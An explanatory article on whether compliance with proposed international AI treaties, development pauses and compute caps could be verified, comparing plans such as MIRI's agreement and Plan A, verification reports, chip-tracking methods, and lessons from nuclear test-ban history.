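# What happens to AI treaties, pauses and compute caps if compliance cannot be verified

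## What the plans limit and what monitoring must show

Several research groups have published plans for international agreements that would halt the development of the most powerful AI systems or cap its scale, though no such agreement is in force. The plans differ in what they prohibit and for how long, but they all limit computing power ("compute"), because building such systems today requires enormous amounts of it.

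All of the plans need ways for each party to verify that the others are keeping the rules. A country that stops while a rival continues in secret falls behind without becoming any safer. Researchers disagree about how well verification can work. Some think that inspectors, chip records and intelligence agencies could together catch any violation that matters. Others expect hidden chips or training methods that need less compute to defeat these checks, and a few would rather design plans that still work despite some cheating.

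### Training, inference and the units

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what it produces from a given input. During training, computers work through huge quantities of data and adjust the parameters a little at a time. The long first stage, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities. Developers then train it further in post-training, for instance to follow instructions or write software, which usually takes far less computing. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. Developers can get better results by spending more computing on each task during inference, which is called inference-time scaling, so a rule about training alone does not cover everything that makes a model capable.

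The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second, and the two units are often confused because their abbreviations are nearly identical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats total FLOP as a rough guide to what a model will be able to do, and FLOP per second as a guide to what a cluster could train.

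Clusters contain different chips, so the plans need a common unit of speed, and most writers use Nvidia's H100. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second, or roughly 10¹⁵. In their example, sixteen H100s running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. At the same speed per chip, about 120 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and about 120,000 could reach 10²⁷ (ignoring the losses that come with very large clusters).

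The plans limit FLOP as a stand-in for dangerous abilities, which they are meant to prevent. Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose proposal would stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In a post on its thresholds, MIRI grants that limiting abilities directly would be better. But developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be impossible to contain, whereas a FLOP limit can apply before training starts. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities miss the failures nobody thought to test for.

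Nobody knows where to set the compute limit. Scaling laws are formulas that relate the compute used in training to a model's error in predicting text, but that error is an imperfect guide to real-world abilities. The formulas also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly. MIRI therefore calls its own threshold a gamble. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which put 98 statements to 166 experts, found that they generally agreed there should be several types of threshold but were divided over what role training compute should play.

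### Why monitors would watch chips

Software is nearly impossible to control physically, because anyone can copy it for almost nothing, send it across a border or alter it in a moment. In the chapter *How to not build AGI* of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre contrasts it with large amounts of compute, which he compares to enriched uranium because they are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Chips also have serial numbers, draw power and give off heat.

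AI chips are expensive enough that few people own many. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, and frontier development takes thousands of such chips. Very few firms can make them, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU*, an Existential Risk Observatory study of how compute agreements might be enforced. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips require. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors with access to a few sites could therefore count nearly every new AI chip.

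That advantage applies only to future production, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips already exist. It also depends on a clear distinction between AI chips and ordinary ones, which Scher and colleagues say does not exist. Their definition is therefore based on the combined capacity of a cluster, whatever chips it contains. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialized AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used for a violation.

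### The caps in four plans

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare name a numerical cap. These are the plans of Scher, Al Ramiah and Aguirre, and *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. Miotti had earlier co-written *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft whose main provision would ban developing AI systems above a set amount of compute. The figures below come from the appendix to *How to Catch a GPU*.

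| Plan | Prohibited above | Monitored, reported or licensed above | Speed prohibited above | Speed or capacity regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | no figure | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, and any change that raises a model's capability | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
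| Keep the Future Human (Aguirre) | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

Two entries simplify their sources. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP only as a figure that regulatory proposals often use to trigger closer scrutiny, but Koopmanschap, a co-author of their paper, lists it as a prohibition in another co-authored paper. *How to Catch a GPU* presents Aguirre's middle tier as a licensing threshold, but his own chapter requires reporting at that tier and ties licences to levels of capability.

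The strictest and loosest caps differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, so at the same price per operation a run of 10²⁷ would cost about a billion. Existing models had already exceeded the lower cap when MIRI proposed it. DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above their cap as of mid-2025. Models whose parameters are public cannot be recalled, so they set a separate, lower limit on post-training that would let people keep using the old models but not improve them much. A reader commenting on the MIRI post noted that this goes far beyond existing law. The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models as a systemic risk from 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 starts its definition of a frontier model at 10²⁶, but neither law bans models above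 its threshold.

MIRI sets its cap so low to leave a margin, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires and an agreement would take a year or two to come into force. Aguirre's higher cap has the narrower purpose of preventing a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to stop general AI powerful enough to disrupt society. Choosing a cap therefore partly means deciding which danger to leave to other rules.

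The caps also cover different compute. The MIRI rule proposed by Scher and colleagues limits the operations in a training run. Aguirre's limit applies to all the compute behind a model's output. An appendix to Keep the Future Human lists data preparation, training, fine-tuning, and the inference that produces the answer. If another AI model generated some of the data, that model's compute counts too, back to the point where a human made a significant change. An inspector checking the MIRI rule needs to know what a cluster did during one run, but checking Aguirre's limit can mean tracing compute through earlier models, which requires many more records. Aguirre hopes chips will eventually produce those records in cryptographic form.

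At the H100's rated speed, a limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is equivalent to about 100 H100s, and a limit of 10²⁰ to about 100,000. The MIRI plan's 16-chip threshold is by far the lowest. It follows from the training cap, since anyone below the threshold would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

### The three tasks of monitoring

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. Monitoring then divides into three tasks, each with its own test of success.

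Monitors must keep known chips to permitted uses, and they succeed if no declared facility breaks the rules. The proposed tools include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs to check whether the results match. If doubt remains, the authorities can stop all training at a data center by cutting its power.

They must also track every relevant new chip from the factory to a monitored facility, with a record of each step from fabrication through packaging to installation. If that fails, governments could again use a blunter measure and halt production at the few plants that make these chips.

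The remaining task is to find chips that nobody declared. Satellite images, electricity records, sales documents and whistleblowers can all help, but the authorities cannot cut the power to a building they do not know about. Lower caps also make this task harder to a greater degree than the other two. Koopmanschap and Barten call the amount of computing below which a measure stops working the enforcement breaking point. They expect the search for hidden chips to reach that point well before the other two tasks do, with satellites likely to struggle somewhere below 10,000 H100-equivalents.

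The tasks depend on one another. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the hidden stock cannot grow, so the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. If that search fails, even the best instruments in declared data centers will miss the chips that owners did not declare.

Even so, two of the four plans with caps give the least attention to the search for hidden capacity. The tables in *How to Catch a GPU* show no measures for it in Aguirre's proposal or in that of Al Ramiah and colleagues, although the text of the latter briefly mentions satellite and energy monitoring. Aguirre argues that the supply chain is so narrow that checking compliance would require the cooperation of only a few large companies. This is a good argument about chips that have not yet been made, but Scher and colleagues, replying to a version of it, point out that the danger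 comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which does not fall just because far more new chips are being produced.

### How weak verification ends a plan

The simplest way for a plan to fail is for someone to complete a violation before anyone notices. A low cap is much easier to break in secret because it takes fewer chips, but breaking it also achieves less. About 120 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and at the 2025 price they would cost under $4 million. Reaching 10²⁷ in the same time would take 120,000, which would cost nearly $4 billion and fill an industrial site. Scher and colleagues set their cap below the level at which they expect danger, so a violator who just crosses it gets a model of a kind that was public in 2025. Their plan fails if a violator uses enough compute, or good enough algorithms, to exhaust the whole margin. They allow no exceptions at that point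 because, although nuclear non-proliferation has survived several new nuclear states, they regard one superintelligence built anywhere as a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war.

A plan can also collapse even if nobody cheats. Scher and colleagues expect that if declarations are voluntary, the United States and China will each assume the other is hiding chips. Leaders may then weigh the risk of a rival's covert project against the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance its rival has a hidden cluster, and that monitoring would find such a cluster 80 percent of the time. If a search finds nothing, the chance is still about 8 percent. If monitoring would find only half of such clusters, it is about 18 percent. Whether the government would accept an 8 percent chance depends on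 what it thinks the cluster could do, and the calculation assumes it believes the detection rate. This is a reason for the MIRI plan to let the United States and China each run their own checks alongside the shared inspectorate, since a finding that satisfies neutral experts does little to keep a government in the agreement if that government doesn't trust it.

The last possibility is that governments that foresee either of these outcomes may decline to sign, or sign something smaller. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect, and the parties went on testing underground. A second commenter on the MIRI post suggests that superintelligence might one day need only 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100. No inspectorate could police that, and the commenter concludes that a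 plan should not depend on policing it. If breaking the cap still took large clusters, negotiators who followed the 1963 example would raise it until those clusters were too big to hide, and the treaty would then permit every model below the higher cap.

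## The view that compliance can be verified well enough

Nobody knows whether superintelligence will ever need as little as 10²⁰ FLOP. Researchers who think verification can work well enough base their plans on present conditions, in which building a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips. They argue that governments can find and watch clusters of that size. Monitors would not have to catch every stray chip, as long as any secret project big enough to matter would probably be detected or would progress too slowly to be worth the risk.

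These researchers also think governments can improve verification by working on it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cites the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. The treaty came after new ways of checking missiles gave negotiators options they had lacked.

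### A halt that starts with inspectors

MIRI's agreement, published in November 2025, has the most detailed rules. Scher and colleagues put the United States and China on an Executive Council that governs it, with a technical body to coordinate the restrictions and checks. The council could admit other powerful states, but the rules can change faster when fewer parties have to agree. Nearly every other country would have to join the agreement, though not the council. Scher and colleagues estimate that a deal between only the United States and China would fail, probably within a couple of years, once the next-closest developer caught up.

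Anyone could train a model using less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval, and inspectors would check that the run used only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar algorithm in such a run would be evidence that somebody had done prohibited research. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal.

To enforce those limits, the member states would first have to find existing chips. Intelligence agencies and police would lead the search, and they could use compulsory reports and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspect site at another party's request. No one could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Officials would track new chips from the factory to prevent smuggling, and export controls would keep chips and chipmaking equipment from countries outside the agreement.

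Inside a monitored facility, inspectors would first check whether the chips were running existing models, which would remain legal, or training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect this to require continuous physical access at first. They hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips will later do some of this checking, which would allow a wider range of uses with fewer inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also supports starting with human inspectors, who could immediately begin counting chips and installing cameras if they had access to data centers. The cameras would help make sure that declared chips stayed where they were.

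The agreement would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, and it provides for sanctions and stronger measures against violators. Scher and colleagues think monitors could track the researchers because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The halt might last for decades. One condition they suggest for ending it is a record of several years of success in alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

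Scher and colleagues believe that the measures in their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today". The timing matters because the agreement mainly controls training, so it has to begin before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. After that, governments would also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run data centers probably did not exist, but they warned that governments might build them once they recognized the strategic importance of superintelligence. The agreement also depends on AI gaining most of its ability from large training runs, and inference-time scaling was already an early sign that this might be changing.

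They say that the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments acted soon, but that the technical situation could deteriorate if governments delayed. They give no date after which the agreement would stop being sufficient. They are also less certain about hidden projects than their headline claim suggests, conceding that it is hard to predict how well their measures would prevent a member state from running one in secret.

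*An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* argues that inspectors alone could probably verify quite detailed rules by working alongside a laboratory's staff and watching what they do. Such rules might limit post-training or ban AI systems from carrying out AI research on their own. The essay concludes that an international slowdown is already technically possible and lacks only political will. This is plausible for laboratories that inspectors can enter, but inspecting those would not rule out the existence of others that inspectors don't know about.

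### Keeping a secret project small

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecast *AI 2027*, published the other detailed proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, presents the plan as a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. The group describes Plan A as a recommendation and not a prediction, though its members think it plausible enough to aim for.

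Development would continue for part of that time, whereas MIRI would stop it at once. A summary in the Japanese trade press, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, gives the dates. In 2029 the United States and China agree to suspend the development of new models while existing ones keep running. From 2030 to 2035 the countries in the deal use AI increasingly widely but hold its abilities at the level of top human experts. From 2035 they keep that limit while researchers work on alignment, and they begin to lift it in 2040.

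Because the two governments do not trust each other, the deal has to be worth making even for a government that expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* describes the proposal, under which the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and then put both old and new chips in secure data centers that each side could audit. Controlling the supply is the easy part, because only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, can design AI chips.

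According to a short news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan would track 98.5 percent of chips. The plan's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. If 1.5 percent of them went untracked, that would be three million, 25 times the number needed to perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. They would presumably be scattered among many owners, and a violator would have to gather them without attracting attention. Even so, a gap of that size would be too large for MIRI's agreement, which forbids unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

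Plan A can tolerate more hidden compute because the threat from a secret project depends on how it compares with the declared ones. In a branch of the scenario with a covert project, the violator has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while about half of the world's 200 million are used for AI research and development. The declared projects therefore have roughly 200 times as much compute, and since compute drives much of the progress in AI, the secret project advances slowly. A government that hid 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage as long as everyone else openly had far more powerful AI, but the same chips might matter a great deal if the world had dismantled its chip industry.

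This argument is strongest while the declared projects are still advancing. Once they stop at the ceiling, a covert project can start to catch up. The scenario avoids that outcome because governments become very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, so the plan depends on detection improving during the 2030s. The plan also makes all AI research public, which could help a covert project. This is one reason the plan tries to make progress more by adding compute than by finding new algorithms.

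The news summary gives two further conditions: the verification technology would take one or two years to develop, and it would be about ten years before anyone could build compute that governments could not track. If the ten years began with the 2029 deal, they would end in 2039, just before the ceiling was due to lift. That leaves almost no room for error in a forecast about hardware that does not exist yet.

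In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's members write that many of them had different intuitions about covert projects while working on the plan, and that they still have "substantial uncertainty". *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* also mentions that some equipment is still missing, in particular the means to modify existing data centers so that they can run models but not train them.

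### Why several kinds of evidence matter

Under either plan, a government has to decide how far to trust a report that found no violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, recommends six largely independent layers of evidence collection. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself if governments implemented it fully.

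| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of what they do for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
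| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate the total computing, and trusted computers check whether the declared jobs account for it | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a need for separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff have a confidential way, and a reason, to report violations | A small and loyal group may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
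| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, cyber operations and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Together the layers have to cover both declared and hidden compute, including chips scattered across many sites. A country could refuse a check, but Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation, so inspectors would not need to prove what the country was hiding.

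The layers need to be independent so that a violator has to defeat each one separately. In the earlier example, a search that would find half of all hidden clusters found none, which lowered the chance that a rival had one from 30 percent to only about 18 percent. With six independent layers that would each find half, all six would miss a hidden cluster only once in 64 times, and if none of them found anything, the chance would fall below 1 percent. But if any trick that defeated one layer also defeated the rest, the chance would stay at about 18 percent however many layers there were.

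The detection rates in this example are invented, and real layers are unlikely to be so independent. Scher and colleagues note that, with current technology, inspectors cannot check how chips are used unless they know where the chips are, so evidence about an undeclared site would come mostly from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If three independent layers each detected half of violations and all found nothing, the government would still face a 5 percent chance that its rival was cheating. If a loyal crew could keep quiet and lie well, whistleblower programs and interviews would fail together, and the chance would be about 10 percent. The case for six layers is therefore much stronger at declared data centers than at hidden ones.

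The layers are also at different stages of development. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, and intelligence agencies already exist. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every practical problem they identified, but they expect violators will be able to get around the chip features and external devices until substantially more research is done. They want governments and companies to fund that research, run pilot programs and have independent teams try to defeat the equipment. They also warn that verification could leak secrets or concentrate power in whoever controls it.

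Baker and colleagues' conclusions apply only to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. At the speed assumed earlier, 2,000 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in two months, ten times MIRI's limit. A violator could break that limit with 120 chips. Even if all six layers worked as well as Baker and colleagues hope, this would be good evidence that the higher caps in the other plans can be verified, but much weaker evidence that MIRI's can.

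### What governments would have to build

Harack and colleagues look at a wider range of agreements and rate whether each could be verified today and after five years of serious government effort. They judge that countries pooling resources for a common project could already verify what happens to those resources. Rules about the computations inside data centers, including limits on AI training, could not be verified today but could be after the five years. Even then, the prospects for verifying agreements on weapons that use AI would remain limited, because militaries have strong reasons not to let rivals examine the weapons.

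Outside observers can see a country building data centers and power plants, but they cannot reliably tell what the computers are doing. Harack and colleagues therefore rely on schemes in which the inspected country cooperates. One of these would need special-purpose verification devices in the country's data centers and a separate data center that both sides had checked and trusted. Computers in the separate data center could examine sensitive records and report only whether the records showed compliance with the rules.

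The report's "yes" carries some weight because Harack and colleagues chose difficult assumptions. They assume that developers can train a large model across many sites almost as efficiently as at one, so inspectors have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. They also assume that algorithms may improve quickly, which would greatly increase what a given amount of compute can do. Intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to regulate even that work in detail without exposing it.

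The need for secrecy probably explains most of the disagreement with MIRI about timing. The Oxford report, which Scher co-authored, rates data center rules as unverifiable today, while MIRI, his own group, believes its agreement would be technically sufficient today. MIRI's agreement would begin with inspectors who have continuous access to the chips, and Scher and colleagues list the possible leak of sensitive information among its drawbacks. Harack and colleagues are looking for a method that governments could accept without that risk. A government frightened enough to let foreign inspectors into its data centers could start sooner.

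Their assumption about algorithms matters because, if algorithms improved quickly, legal training runs could produce more and more dangerous models even while inspectors verified a FLOP limit perfectly. The report's "yes" means only that governments could check whether a data center had followed a rule. Baker and colleagues also leave to other researchers the question of whether the rule would still prevent the danger.

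Engineers have since proposed more specific designs for the devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps compute a hash of the data, a short code that changes if the data changes. The owner keeps the data, but an auditor can later demand it and check it against the hashes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published on MIRI's website, describes a similar design in which auditors examine a random sample of the records to keep the cost down. The records could show whether the chips were training or running a model, and whether the model was an approved one.

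The most useful feature of this approach is that the two sides would need to trust very little of the same equipment. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that both would have to trust only some simple analog parts, which both could inspect. That would avoid the problem of untrusted suppliers, one of the worst weaknesses of security features inside the chips. But the approach is still a design. Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that the people involved had mostly agreed on what a minimal working product should do, but were still finishing the papers on its overall architecture. Only hostile testing can establish how well such devices resist a state that is determined to fool them.

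### The assumptions behind all four

The MIRI agreement, Plan A, the RAND paper and the Oxford report all conclude that verification is possible, but the people behind them overlap. Scher had a part in the Oxford report, Miles Brundage helped write both that report and the RAND paper, and Scher and colleagues thank Larsen, Kokotajlo and Cankaya for comments on their draft. The shared conclusion is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from four unconnected groups.

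All four works assume that dangerous AI will continue to need a large amount of specialized hardware. Harack and colleagues expect this to remain true even if AI methods change, because specialized chips do the work so much better than other hardware. Scher and colleagues are less confident. They say that a new approach that used far less compute would defeat their agreement, which is one reason they restrict research. The four works also depend on governments being able to find and monitor nearly all of that hardware, at least in the quantities that matter for their rules.

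They also need the United States and China to cooperate, since neither can inspect the other's data centers by force. Baker and colleagues think that a terrorist attack using AI, or a near miss, could quickly lead to such cooperation, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did between Washington and Moscow. Scher and colleagues believe that leaders would act if they understood the risk of extinction, but saw no sign of sufficient concern in mid-2025. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted Plan A's political schedule. To the reader, the plan seemed to require political leaders to have accepted by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is inseparable from the rivalry with China, though most politicians treat the two as unrelated.

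## The view that verification cannot carry a treaty

Some writers doubt that verification could sustain an agreement between the United States and China, even if both wanted one. Some of them think monitors could never learn enough about what a rival is doing. Others expect governments to refuse the access monitors would need, or fear what an international body with that much access might become.

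### How better checks can make agreement harder

Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, tests verification on a much milder rule than a halt. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, imagines that the United States and China agree to ban training runs above a set amount of compute unless the developer declares them in advance and lets monitors watch. Laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical body would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Neither country would have to stop developing AI, but each would know what the other was about to train.

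Governments would accept this only if they valued warning more than secrecy. Daley finds that plausible as long as neither side expects a small lead to last. If a lead could become permanent, the country in front would have no reason to give notice, and better monitoring equipment would not change that. He therefore assumes that both sides want the deal and asks how verification could still fail.

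His argument begins with the premise that any evidence that reassures an inspector also gives a rival information. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have used this premise to explain why arms control is so rare. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, so a satellite can count them without revealing much more. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector may have to enter the plant to find out which. A training cluster is a visible industrial site, but the same chips may serve ordinary customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector checking one run could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its compute, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organizes its work.

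A government that fears such leaks will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. AI tools could help the rival by spotting an illegal run in power or network records, but they could also find secrets in data that had seemed harmless. Analysts might even work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments by combining a series of bare compliance reports with satellite images and hiring records. The rival can also store the data, so the inspected country has to worry about what future tools will find.

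Daley draws the last premise, about domestic politics, from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Engineers can measure how often an instrument misses a violation, but governments still have to decide how many misses to accept. Opponents of a treaty can present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. To satisfy them, negotiators ask for more access, which revives the fear of spying and restarts the cycle.

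This is a believable account of how talks could collapse, but it doesn't show that they must. Much depends on whether each new demand for access is smaller or larger than the one before. If each were half the size of the last, the total would never exceed twice the first demand, and negotiators could plan for it. If each were larger than the last, no offer would be enough. Daley doesn't estimate which is more likely. He thinks governments can slow the cycle but not end it.

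Daley proposes that the equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it could reveal, and that the inspected country should be able to check what information has left the site. He calls this filterability, and the Oxford report's jointly trusted data center is one attempt at it. He says recent research has measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but that this is far from showing that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. He also wants a panel that both sides trust to test claims about evasion, so that opponents can't start a new engineering dispute every time a deal is close.

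### Three inspections or seven

Daley's main historical example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Daley regards both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt to accept.

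The declassified files support him. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the earlier American figure of 20 inspections to the idea of sampling 20 percent of unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 events a year. If the Soviet Union had hidden ten tests among 100 events and inspectors had chosen sites at random, seven inspections would have had about a 53 percent chance of finding at least one test, and three about a 27 percent chance. Real inspectors would have chosen better than chance, and a fairly small risk of exposure might have deterred Moscow. But no calculation could show that 53 percent was enough and 27 percent was not, and neither came near the ironclad system that conservative Republican senators had demanded.

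The United States was also more flexible on the number of inspections than it appeared. President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, if the two sides could agree on how to carry them out. In April 1963 the press reported that Britain and the United States had offered a fixed total of inspections spread over seven years. The total was believed to be 30, or slightly more than four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. The two sides were then little more than one inspection a year apart, but they still had no deal. The U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections when the final talks opened in July.

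Negotiating over the number could not have solved this, because Khrushchev hated the idea of any foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Burr and Montford quote his memoirs, where he wrote that inspectors would have discovered "we were in a relatively weak position". He had some reason to be suspicious, since American officials also saw inspection as a way to open up Soviet society. The episode is good evidence that checking compliance is hard to separate from spying.

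The nuclear test ban talks also show how opponents of a treaty can use doubts about verification. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about verification, but they also wanted to continue testing to keep the country's lead in nuclear weapons. The physicist Edward Teller, who also supported testing, argued that secret underground explosions made a full ban unworkable. New American data suggested that tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than an international conference of experts had found in 1958. The data turned out to be misleading, but only after it had made the negotiations harder. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted that the American position on inspections carried some risk, but thought the country would be in more danger without a treaty.

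The premise about better analysis fits this history less well. Washington reduced its demand from 20 inspections to seven while seismology was improving, and The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* noted that the advances made any insistence on inspectors look unwarranted. Better instruments seem to have narrowed the dispute, probably because a distant seismograph reveals little besides tremors. AI monitoring would have the same effect only if engineers could build instruments that also reveal little beyond what they are meant to detect.

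Later nuclear agreements suggest that governments can sometimes overcome their fear of spying. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that nearly all states had agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, relied on data exchanges and inspections that covered only part of the arsenals. Both governments accepted the remaining doubt. Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, conclude that technology has limited nuclear verification but that the main obstacles have been political.

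### Distrust and missing leverage

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go much further than Daley and call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. They disclose that an AI model largely wrote the section containing this claim and that they then edited it. One reason they give is that the same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see. This is a serious problem for rules about how people use AI, but a compute cap limits training, which takes far more visible equipment.

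They also say that computing time, trained models and engineering talent cannot be inspected or limited. Yet they propose strict export controls on chips and cloud services, which would require officials to track much of the same hardware. They point to alleged chip smuggling through Singapore and to Chinese organizations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Those cases show how badly controls can fail when the target country doesn't cooperate. A treaty member would have agreed to open its data centers, though one that intended to cheat could also try smuggling or cloud services.

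They worry most that China would sign an agreement and break it, while American law forced American companies to comply. If they are right, even a modest agreement with China is not worth having, and they believe that Soviet cheating on arms treaties supports their view. Baker, however, reports that the two superpowers are widely thought to have mostly kept their arms limitation treaties, and that the strongest verification systems had no known major failures. Weaker systems repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites. This record can't include violations that nobody discovered, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that verifying an adversary's compliance is almost impossible.

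Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher at Deakin University, argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that AI governance can borrow the thresholds and crisis channels of nuclear arms control but not its means of enforcement. He contrasts nuclear weapons programs, which need rare materials and visible facilities, with AI, which needs data, algorithms, computing and talent that are spread across the world economy. He adds that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei within a year of Washington tightening its chip controls.

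This argument is weakest for computing, because few companies can make the best chips. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, considers that supply chain a significant source of leverage in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. This leverage may shrink, since the SMIC example shows that a country can respond to being cut off by building its own industry. But Washington was trying to restrain China against its will, whereas China would agree to have such factories monitored under the plans described earlier. The example is therefore more relevant to forcing a holdout to stop than to checking that a member complies.

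Amir also claims that a freeze fails as soon as one party suspects another of cheating. An example of Carlsmith's suggests otherwise. Suppose a government thinks the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Suppose also that it would win any race it entered. If it cares only about survival, holding back is safer as long as it puts the chance that its rival is cheating below 80 percent.

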